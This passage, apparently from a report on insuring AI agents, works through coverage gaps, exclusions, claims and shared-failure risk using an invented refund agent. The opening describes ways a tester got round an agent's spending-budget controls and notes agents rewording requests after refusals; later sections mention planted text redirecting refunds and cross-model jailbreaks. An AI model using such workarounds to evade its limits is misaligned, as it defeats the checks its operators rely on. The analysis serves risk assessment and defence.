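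Chen tested several ways to cheat the budget, and two worked against earlier versions of the rules. In one, a $500 refund exceeded the budget, but ten $50 coupons each counted as too small to price, so the agent could give away the same $500. In the other, the rules treated a command to delete a database table as an ordinary outside message and priced it at 230 instead of 1,000.

Under the revised rules, the system reads the hidden command before pricing it, adds up each customer's payments, and prices a group of coupons before paying any of them. These changes stopped both attacks. But the system can't price the whole group in advance if a customer asks for one coupon a day. With a budget of 500, it would still pay seven coupons, worth $350 in total, before the eighth exceeded the budget. A thief with ten accounts could do this ten times unless the retailer recognised that the accounts belonged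 to one person.

An agent that keeps rewording a request may also eventually find a wording that the software prices too low, even if nobody planned it. In Chen's live test, models typically made one or two more priced requests after a refusal. The insurer should therefore count repeated attempts as a warning sign.

The insurer can avoid much of this by basing most of the premium on figures that the agent provider doesn't produce. For the refund agent, the card processor's total of refunds paid is a good measure of exposure, and extra lookups don't change it. Trace scores could then adjust the premium within a narrow range, such as 10% either way, which would limit the gain from manipulating them.

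## Reading the policy and proving a claim

The retailer gets nothing for a loss that its policy's wording doesn't cover. Policies written for AI are still uncommon, so after a loss most companies will look first at the ordinary business insurance they already have.

### Four losses and four ordinary policies

Cyber insurance mainly pays for break-ins and data leaks. Professional liability insurance pays when a client loses money because of the policyholder's mistakes, and technology companies buy a version called technology errors and omissions. General liability insurance pays when the policyholder injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Crime insurance pays for stolen money.

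The table shows how policies with typical wording might respond to four of the refund agent's losses if they don't mention AI.

| Loss | Cyber | Professional liability | General liability | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update pays 2,000 unwarranted refunds | Probably not, since nobody broke in | No, the retailer lost its own money | No | Probably not, since nobody stole anything |
| Planted text sends refunds to a thief | Uncertain | No, the retailer lost its own money | No | Uncertain |
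| The agent emails one customer's records to another | Probably | Possibly, if the customer sues | Possibly, as a breach of privacy | No |
| An email misstates the returns policy and a customer sues | Probably not | Possibly, if customer service counts as a professional service | No, the customer lost only money | No |

The faulty update that caused the bad weekend described earlier fits none of the four. Cyber insurance looks the most promising, but most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report. An agent can cause a loss without such an event by misusing access that its owner gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of a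 credential. The bad weekend is such a case, because the agent used its own key and every refund was within its $500 limit.

The cyber insurers in the report offer only partial reassurance. QBE says its policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That would help with leaked records, but the bad weekend involves no such incident. Beazley says it is developing new coverage, and an executive at MSIG expects insurers to keep reviewing their wording. If an agent is working as designed and makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the decision as a non-cyber event.

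A policy may not pay for what an agent does if it defines a "user" as an employee or contractor. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes advice to security chiefs to check how their policies define the term.

Planted text at least involves an attacker, but the attacker never logs in. Leung and colleagues cite "unauthorised access to a computer system" as an example of contested wording because it's unclear whether it covers prompt injection. The retailer would argue that planted text is as much an intrusion as malicious software. The insurer could reply that the agent had permission to read the delivery note and to pay the refund.

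Even if the retailer won that argument, many cyber policies pay little or nothing for the stolen money itself. Crime insurance might cover it, but CSIS says most enterprises don't carry it. Crime policies also tend to distinguish between manipulating a computer and deceiving an employee, and talking an AI agent into making a payment falls somewhere in between.

The leaked records are the easiest loss to match to a policy. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, calls cyber policies currently the most stable source of cover for AI risks. The retailer should still check that its policy covers accidental disclosure as well as hacking.

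Fenwick also points out that cover usually depends on how the claimant frames the complaint, not on the technology. If a customer complains that the retailer exposed her records, the retailer would turn to its cyber policy, but if she complains of careless advice in the same email, the retailer would need professional liability cover, which many retailers don't buy.

### Silent coverage

Every "possibly" in the table marks silent coverage, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI losses and so may cover them. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk, and the retailer can't count on being paid. According to CSIS, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, though AIUC has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells explicit AI cover.

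Insurers had the same problem, known as "silent cyber", with hacking losses under policies that predated such losses. The NotPetya attack of 2017 made them aware of it, and Lloyd's then required property policies to expressly cover or exclude cyber losses.

Leung and colleagues mapped how far insurers have done the same for AI. They compared 55 threats with 26 policies and exclusions and found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these 461, 53% were affirmative coverage (cover that names AI losses), 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions.

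The 53% is an upper limit, because the researchers relied on public materials such as product pages, not signed contracts, and counted a threat as affirmatively covered if a broad phrase such as "AI agent failure" plausibly included it. By this method, AIUC's policy covers 44 of the threats and Munich Re's aiSure only 12, but a high count doesn't show that an insurer will pay a claim.

For the most part, insurance policies still neither affirmatively cover nor exclude two of the refund agent's weak points. One is a malicious instruction that the courier's server could put in a tool's description. The other is the lethal trifecta described earlier, which no product on the map affirmatively covers or excludes.

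The available cover also corresponds poorly to reported incidents. A companion paper matched the threats with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be more common than this suggests, since a slow decline rarely makes the news.

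### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions, which *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) summarises.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
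| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" refers to a list of wrongs that includes defamation and some breaches of privacy. CG 40 48, published as Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". The refund agent's language model clearly meets this definition.

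These forms would take little coverage away from the retailer for mistaken refunds, because general liability insurance never paid for them. They matter more if the agent reveals a customer's records in an email, because CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 would both undermine the argument that general liability should pay.

The phrase "arising out of" will probably cause disputes. Suppose an engineer's faulty template, not the model, puts one customer's details in another's email. The retailer could argue that ordinary software caused the injury, while the insurer could argue that it still arose out of generative AI because the agent chose to send the message.

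Some insurers' own exclusions go much further. W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints the wording, which removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The listed examples include promises by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", so a company in Air Canada's position would have no cover. Because an allegation is enough, a customer suing over a human employee's mistake could leave the retailer without cover for the claim by also blaming the chatbot.

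CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report by The Information that state commissioners had approved over 80% of requests. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August. Insurers file state by state, so one insurer's exclusion can account for many records.

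An approved exclusion isn't necessarily in use. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own. But ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions specifically for agentic AI, and these could matter more to the retailer than the first three.

An insurer can also reduce cover without adding an AI exclusion, by narrowing a definition or revising the main form. Fenwick therefore advises policyholders to review the whole policy at renewal. A retailer that searched only for "artificial intelligence" could miss the change.

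#### Do exclusions help?

Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler that insurers must be willing to accept an exposure for the premium they collect. He argued that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse a customer altogether. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re says that general liability insurers don't currently model or price AI risks. If so, a retailer without an agent pays the same premium as one with a risky agent, and so subsidises it.

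CSIS replies that, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That is fair for risks like the $2 million leak in the earlier pricing example, which could bankrupt a small company, but too strong for the refund agent's everyday mistakes, which the retailer can budget for. Replacement cover may also be hard to find. In August, Rosanes reported that there was no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) to replace what the exclusions removed. Buyers of non-admitted policies often have no state fund to protect them if the insurer fails.

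Even the broadest exclusions leave ambiguity. Berkley defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which might cover a spam filter. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

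The case for exclusions is therefore much stronger when they are narrow and the retailer can buy the missing cover elsewhere. Competition may discourage broad exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, because aggressive exclusions make a policy less attractive. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* notes that buyers may also be able to negotiate an exclusion's wording.

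### Policies that name AI

CSIS and Leung et al. describe several affirmative products. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives more detail on Testudo's policy, as planned before its launch in January 2026.

| Policy | Losses it names | Limit or main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Agents' made-up answers, data leaks and infringement of intellectual property | Up to $50 million, tied to an AIUC-1 audit |
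| Armilla | Underperformance, made-up answers, inaccuracies and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below an agreed target | Insurer and customer must first agree on the measure |
| Testudo | Other people's claims over AI output, including errors, defamation and data leaks | Only for companies that use AI, not those that develop it |
| AXA XL's addition to cyber policies | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act | Only for a company's own generative models |

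Late in the year, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as covering events outside standard cyber and general liability policies. In December, the cyber insurer Coalition announced additions to "expand and affirm" its cover for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

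The conditions immediately rule out some products. AXA XL's product wouldn't help the retailer because it relies on another company's model. The retailer would have qualified for Testudo's plan, but its agent provider would not have if the provider had customised a model to build the agent.

The word "liability" can mislead buyers even more. Testudo's policy pays for financial loss that a third party suffers through errors in AI output. It would fit a claim by the customer who relied on a false promise, but not the bad weekend, when the retailer lost its own money. A retailer worried about mistaken refunds needs a clause that covers its own losses, whatever the policy is called.

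Munich Re's product avoids the need to prove that someone broke in. The agent provider guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Suppose the provider guarantees that no more than 0.2% of actions in a month will be wrongful refunds (an invented target). The refund agent takes about 8,300 actions in a normal month, so 2,000 extra wrongful refunds would push the rate to nearly 20%. The retailer would need to show only that the agent missed the target.

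Testudo's policy is "claims-made", which means it applies to claims that arrive during the policy period. If the agent makes a false promise in December and the customer complains the following autumn, after the policy has lapsed, the retailer may have no cover.

### Making the claim

In this invented example, the retailer buys a policy that covers its own losses, with the usual $10,000 deductible and $500,000 limit. It stated in its application that it caps refunds at $20,000 a day. One weekend in January, a faulty update makes the agent pay 340 refunds of $400 each before anyone notices. The claim might go as follows.

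1. **Contain the agent.** Staff pause it and revoke its credentials. Policies usually require reasonable steps to limit a loss, so the insurer may refuse to pay for refunds made long after staff knew of the fault.
2. **Preserve the records.** Staff copy the execution trace, the settings and the history of updates before they restore the old version. They also ask the agent provider in writing to keep its own records, because it operates the harness.
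3. **Notify every insurer whose policy might apply.** Nobody knows yet whether this was a fault or a theft, and late notice can defeat a claim. Many policies also require the insurer's consent before the policyholder hires investigators or offers anyone compensation.
4. **Establish the cause.** Investigators rerun the same requests on isolated copies of the old and new versions. If only the new version pays, the update is the likely cause.
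5. **Show that the promised controls were running.** The retailer produces the settings and logs for that weekend, not the ones from its application.
6. **Value the loss.** The retailer compares the trace with the card processor's statement and subtracts whatever it has recovered.

The cause determines which policy to pursue, and different causes leave different evidence.

| What the records show | Likely cause | Policies to try first |
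|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds on unrelated orders, starting just after an update | Faulty update | AI policy |
| Each wrongful refund follows a delivery note with odd instructions | Planted text | AI, crime and cyber policies |
| Requests signed with the agent's key came from an unknown machine | Stolen key | Cyber and crime policies |
| An employee changed the account that receives refunds | Employee theft | Crime policy |

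In US coverage disputes, the policyholder generally has to prove that the loss falls within the policy, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Missing records therefore weaken the retailer's case first, but they can weaken the insurer's later, for example if it needs to show that the agent's model caused a loss and nobody recorded what the model returned. Tamper-evident records with outside copies help whichever side is right.

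To value the loss, the retailer starts with the $136,000 that the agent paid. Forty of the refunds were due anyway, which leaves 300 unwarranted ones worth $120,000. The card processor reverses 60 of these and recovers $24,000. If the policy subtracts recoveries before the deductible, the insurer owes

$120,000 − $24,000 − $10,000 = $86,000

The insurer will notice, however, that an agent with a $20,000 daily cap can't pay $136,000 in two days. Somebody had raised the cap for the Christmas returns and forgotten to lower it. If the policy makes the cap a strict condition of payment, the insurer may refuse the whole claim, although some states restrict such refusals. If the policy excludes only the extra loss that the higher cap allowed, the insurer would cover at most $40,000 of refunds ($20,000 for each day), or $30,000 after the deductible. The retailer should find out which rule applies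 before it signs.

### When an answer was untrue

A false statement in the application can be worse than a control that later lapses, because it can void the whole policy. The best-known recent dispute is *Travelers v. International Control Services*, which the insurer Travelers filed in federal court in Illinois in July 2022. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, had stated in its application for cyber insurance that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, for administrative access. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall, not its servers.

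Travelers asked the court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. In August, the two sides agreed to the rescission, so the manufacturer had no cover for the attack. Because they settled, the court never ruled on whether the answer was false or how much it mattered, and the case sets no precedent. It does show that an insurer will go to court over one answer about security.

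A partly installed control could cause the same trouble for the refund agent. The retailer might believe that it caps refunds when the cap covers card payments but not store credit. Or it might state that a person approves every refund above $200, unaware that the provider lets a second AI agent approve them when staff are busy. Before signing the application, a manager should ask an engineer to test each answer, and should keep the results.

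US insurers generally have to show that a false answer was material, meaning that the truth would have changed the policy's terms or their decision to offer it. Some states also require an intent to deceive. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 is more lenient on careless mistakes. If the insurer would have accepted the risk at a higher premium, it may reduce the claim in proportion. A retailer that paid $18,000 when the insurer would have charged $24,000 would receive 75% of its claim.

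An answer can also become outdated. In the January example, the retailer's statement about its cap was true when the retailer applied for the policy, so the insurer would have a poor case for rescission, but it could still rely on a condition requiring the retailer to report the change. The lawyers writing in National Law Review warn that AI changes fast enough to make even diligent answers obsolete before the next renewal. The retailer can protect itself by dating its answers, stating which version of the agent they describe and telling the insurer about changes in writing.

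### Recovering money from the vendors

Once the insurer pays, it can usually take over the retailer's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). In the January example, that would be the agent provider, which released the faulty update. But the insurer gets only the rights the retailer had, so under the twelve-month cap in the earlier example, the two can recover at most $24,000 between them.

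The agent provider would have the same problem with its model provider if the model were at fault. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, says AI vendors' contracts typically make no promises about performance either. Without one, the retailer may struggle to show that the vendor broke the contract.

The main exception is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all agree to protect customers against certain intellectual property infringement claims. CSIS notes that this protection doesn't cover defamation, AI-driven fraud or harmful autonomous actions, which are much closer to what the refund agent might do.

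CSIS reports that even large companies accept these terms because they can choose from only a handful of leading model providers. The retailer has more choice among agent providers, so it should focus its bargaining on them. It could ask for a higher cap on losses from wrongful payments and leaked data, and for proof that the provider has enough professional liability insurance to cover that cap. It should also check with its own insurer before waiving any right to sue, because the waiver could breach the policy.

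A contractual cap generally binds only the parties to the contract. A customer whose records the agent leaked could sue the agent provider directly, and the $24,000 cap in the retailer's contract wouldn't limit that claim. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. CSIS thinks the lack of a contract left Hugging Face with little leverage, but Hugging Face had also never agreed to a cap.

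## Insuring failures that strike many customers at once

An insurer can absorb one retailer's weekend of losses, even if it recovers only $24,000 from the agent provider. It could face far larger losses if the same faulty update reaches a thousand insured retailers on the same Friday. This is accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Good controls at each retailer don't remove the cause, because no retailer controls the update.

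### How one cause reaches many companies

In 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues use this as an example of a deliberate update with unwanted effects. A similar change could make every refund agent built on the model more likely to accept a weak excuse. The retailers' earlier attack tests would have measured the old behaviour, and a monitor using the same model might also approve the refunds.

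A shared tool server can also cause failures for many customers at once. If 300 retailers use the same courier, an intruder who plants text in the courier's tracking notes reaches 300 refund agents. Trout and colleagues cite a flaw that could have exposed customer records through any agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. They add that security researchers found most of the known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale.

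A single attack may also work on many unrelated agents. Researchers have demonstrated both jailbreaks that work on many models and planted instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. As of July 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, none of these had caused a major loss. The risk is slightly lower because developers replace much of the software every few months, which removes old weaknesses.

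Some shared causes involve no fault in the software. One appeal court ruling could make thousands of deployers liable for their agents' promises overnight.

Leung and colleagues explain why insurers can't simply treat a model failure like a hurricane, which comes from outside the insured businesses and has a strength insurers can measure. A faulty model update has no outside trigger and no agreed scale of severity, so an insurer might learn of it only when claims arrive.

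### How concentrated the model market is

Trout and colleagues say that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They cite Menlo Ventures' *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), which estimated something slightly different, that the three accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs (the connections that let software call a model). The venture capital firm based its estimate on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers and its own model of the market. It has also invested substantially in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

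Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, published shares from its own data.

| Estimate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% | 75.7% |

The estimates give fairly close totals but differ on which provider leads. The difference matters to an insurer because a faulty update normally affects one provider's customers, so the largest single share is a better guide to the worst case than the total for all three. The figures are also over a year old and mostly don't describe agents. Menlo Ventures classed only 16% of large companies' deployments as true agents.

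An insurer would do better to count its own policies. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers for up to $1 million each (all figures invented).

| What the retailers share | Policies | Most the insurer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| The most common model provider | 400 | $400 million |
| The most common agent provider | 250 | $250 million |
| The same courier's server | 300 | $300 million |

The groups overlap, so the insurer shouldn't add them up. It would need to ask for this information in its questionnaire and update it when a retailer changes supplier.

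### What a shared cause does to capital and price

Suppose each of the 1,000 policies has a 1% chance each year of a $1 million loss. The expected cost is

1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year

This figure is the same whether or not the losses are related, but the spread around it is very different. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

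If one shared failure causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is then

√(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 billion ≈ $100 million

Insurers hold capital to pay for bad years, and regulators typically want enough to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. If customers' losses are independent, the insurer's total loss in such a year is about $19 million, so it needs $9 million beyond its expected claims. If the losses share a cause, the total is $1 billion, and the insurer needs $990 million beyond its expected claims.

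Investors want a return on that money. If they want 10% a year (an invented rate), the capital adds $900 to the price of each independent policy and $99,000 to each policy with a shared cause. Before the insurer's other expenses, the prices are $10,900 and $109,000. At $109,000 a year, a retailer would pay more than $1 million in premiums within ten years to insure against a $1 million loss. Leung and colleagues also conclude, without this arithmetic, that a premium high enough to cover the worst shared loss would be more than customers would plausibly pay.

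Selling more policies doesn't reduce the capital needed per policy when losses share a cause. Four times as many policies would turn the $1 billion year into a $4 billion year. If the losses were independent, four times as many policies would only double the standard deviation of total losses, so each policy would need less capital.

Real risks lie between these extremes, and the capital rule can miss a rare shared failure. Suppose only a tenth of each policy's risk is shared, so the shared failure happens once in a thousand years. The once-in-200-years loss is then about $18 million, slightly less than if all the losses were independent. An insurer that held only the required capital would look sound and charge a low price, but the shared failure would still cost it around $1 billion.

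### Making the shared loss smaller

A retailer's controls can't make a faulty update less likely, but some of them limit the damage. If the bad weekend described earlier hit 1,000 retailers at once, the $20,000 daily cap on refunds would cut the insurer's bill from $500 million to at most $30 million. An insurer worried about accumulation therefore has good reason to require hard spending limits, though these don't reduce losses from leaked records.

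Releasing updates gradually would help too. If the agent provider updates 5% of its customers a day and notices a fault after two days, only 100 of the 1,000 retailers are affected. This works only if the agent provider controls the timing. A model provider may withdraw an old model on a single date, which forces all its customers to change at about the same time.

Trout and colleagues also propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate large groups of agents behaving abnormally, similar to trading halts on stock exchanges. A halt would stop wrongful refunds from spreading, but it would also interrupt legitimate service at many retailers. If the retailers' policies covered lost business, the halt itself could lead to many claims at once.

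### Exclusions, limits and several models

The table shows how different responses would change the $1 billion year. The thresholds and limits are invented.

| Response | Insurer pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude failures of model providers | $0 | The retailers |
| Limit each policy to $100,000 for such failures | $100 million | The retailers |
| Spread the policies evenly over three models | $333 million, but three times as often | Nobody, because fewer retailers are affected |
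| Issue a $500 million catastrophe bond | $500 million | The bond's investors |
| Join a mutual that pays losses above $200 million | $200 million | The mutual's members |
| Rely on a government backstop above $200 million | $200 million | Taxpayers |

Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently exclude large outages at model providers and keep policy limits low, in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call these methods blunt but effective, and recommend excluding such losses while insurers can't price them.

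An exclusion protects the insurer by leaving the retailer without cover. It can also be hard to apply. Bad refunds after an update could come from the model, the agent provider's instructions or both, and the insurer would need records to tell which.

A policy with a lower limit for shared failures at least pays the retailer something, but it has to define what counts as one shared failure. If a model gets gradually worse over three weeks, and the provider changes it twice in that time, lawyers could argue that there was one event, two or none. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state what links losses into a single event.

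Munich Re's performance guarantee includes some protection against widespread failures. According to Leung and colleagues, who relied on public materials, the insurer limits its exposure on each guarantee, charges by volume and gets regular reports. Those reports could show early on that many customers' agents are underperforming at the same time.

Using several models reduces the worst loss only if the models fail separately. In the table's example, the expected cost remains $10 million a year, and the insurer still needs far more capital than it would for independent losses. If a tenth of the failures came from a weakness shared by all three models, one year in a thousand would still cost $1 billion. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports that Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warned in their research that losses can spread even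 where companies use different providers. The competition described earlier supports this warning, since some attacks worked across several families of models.

A single retailer can also keep a second model in reserve. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers already do this, which should make an outage less damaging. A reserve model helps much less with bad refunds, because the harness will normally switch when the first model stops answering, not when it gives wrong answers. The retailer also needs to test the second model in advance. And if thousands of companies switch in the same hour, the second provider may be overwhelmed.

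### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

An insurer can pass the loss to a larger company by buying reinsurance, but a reinsurer that covers many insurers may have to pay all of them for the same failure. Two other arrangements bring in new money.

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues propose one for the leading AI developers, modelled on the US nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual that charged safer operators less. Serious incidents fell sharply afterwards. One advantage over insuring retailers is that the mutual's members are the companies that can prevent the failure.

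However, a mutual with three large members does little to spread risk. If one member caused a $1 billion loss and the mutual had no other money, the other two would have to cover most of it. The members also compete fiercely and may be reluctant to let one another's engineers inspect their models. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that a mutual would need help from ordinary insurers and reinsurers, which couldn't supply most of the money.

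Leung and colleagues suggest mutuals for policyholders in the same line of business, such as retailers. Each mutual could pay its members' routine losses and buy protection against larger ones. But it would be especially vulnerable to a shared failure, because retailers with similar agents are likely to use the same suppliers.

Investors in a catastrophe bond put, say, $500 million into a trust and receive high interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. Since the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay.

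Catastrophe bonds are difficult to use for AI failures because the event that triggers payment is hard to define. Leung and colleagues say that no accepted trigger exists for AI. A bond might pay if a model provider's service is down for more than 12 hours, but an update that makes refund agents too generous wouldn't trigger it, because the service would still be running. Tying the bond to total claims would fit the loss better, but investors would have to trust the insurer's underwriting and claims handling. Even in cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

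### Where private cover runs out

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They argue that the losses would be too large for insurers' capital and too closely correlated for pooling to work.

| Event | Estimated US loss | Side of the $50 billion line |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike software outage, 2024 | Tens of billions | Below |
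| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | About $150 billion | Above |
| COVID-19 pandemic | About $20 trillion | Above |

The $50 billion threshold is a rule of thumb, not a calculated figure. Elsewhere, the paper puts the threshold in the "low tens of billions". The comparison also uses losses to the whole economy, including lost output, and insurers pay for only part of those losses. The figure does not mean that $50 billion of insurance is available.

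The shortage can get worse just after a disaster. After the 2001 attacks, insurers began to exclude terrorism. Major construction projects stopped because many loans required terrorism cover. Airlines couldn't fly until the government stepped in. An AI catastrophe could similarly make the refund agent uninsurable at its next renewal, even if the agent had nothing to do with the failure.

### What insurers have modelled

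To decide how much of this risk to accept, insurers need estimates of how large a shared failure might be. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues called on risk-modelling firms to start producing AI catastrophe scenarios, and on Lloyd's and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority to commission or encourage them. A UK parliamentary committee had made a similar call. Trout and colleagues want each scenario to define the event, estimate the largest probable loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, and show how much capital the event would use up. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already produced such scenarios for cyberattacks.

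Another warning came in the autumn, when *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reported that the broker is concerned about failures at major technology providers. Three Aon employees helped write Trout and colleagues' paper, so Aon's concern is not entirely independent support for that paper's argument.

Interactions between agents are even harder to model than a provider's failure. If shopping agents and refund agents at many companies respond to one another, a small error might grow with each response, as in the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. They also say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and tools, which makes it hard to turn even a good scenario into a loss figure.

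### Government backstops and the incentive to prevent losses

A government backstop pays for losses above a set amount. The US system for nuclear accidents, created by the Price-Anderson Act, has three layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for losses above that. Trout and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI.

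One objection to having taxpayers pay for the worst outcomes is moral hazard, since AI companies and their insurers would have less reason to prevent those outcomes. The US terrorism insurance programme, created after the 2001 attacks, gives this objection some support. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has generated moral hazard.

They reply that the design matters, and that under the nuclear system the industry would lose a great deal before the government paid anything. Each operator also has a reason to care about the others' safety, because it would share the cost of their accidents. The government can attach conditions to its promise to pay, such as security requirements, and can charge for it. The nuclear system has earned the government a modest net revenue.

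They also reply that governments already provide an unwritten backstop. A government can't credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help, so AI companies may expect a rescue regardless of the law. A formal scheme could at least make the companies pay for that rescue in advance.

The replies are convincing only if the cost falls on companies that can prevent the failure. A retailer can cap its refunds, but it can't test a model provider's next update before the provider trains it. If retailers and their insurers paid for the lower layers, and contracts still limited model providers' liability to a year's fees, the providers would have little more reason to be careful than they do now. The nuclear precedent supports a scheme in which model providers pay for a large layer below the government's.

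Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, because no AI failure has yet been large enough to force governments to act. They expect the first arrangements to be lower limits for shared failures, exclusions for failures at model providers, and perhaps some small mutuals.
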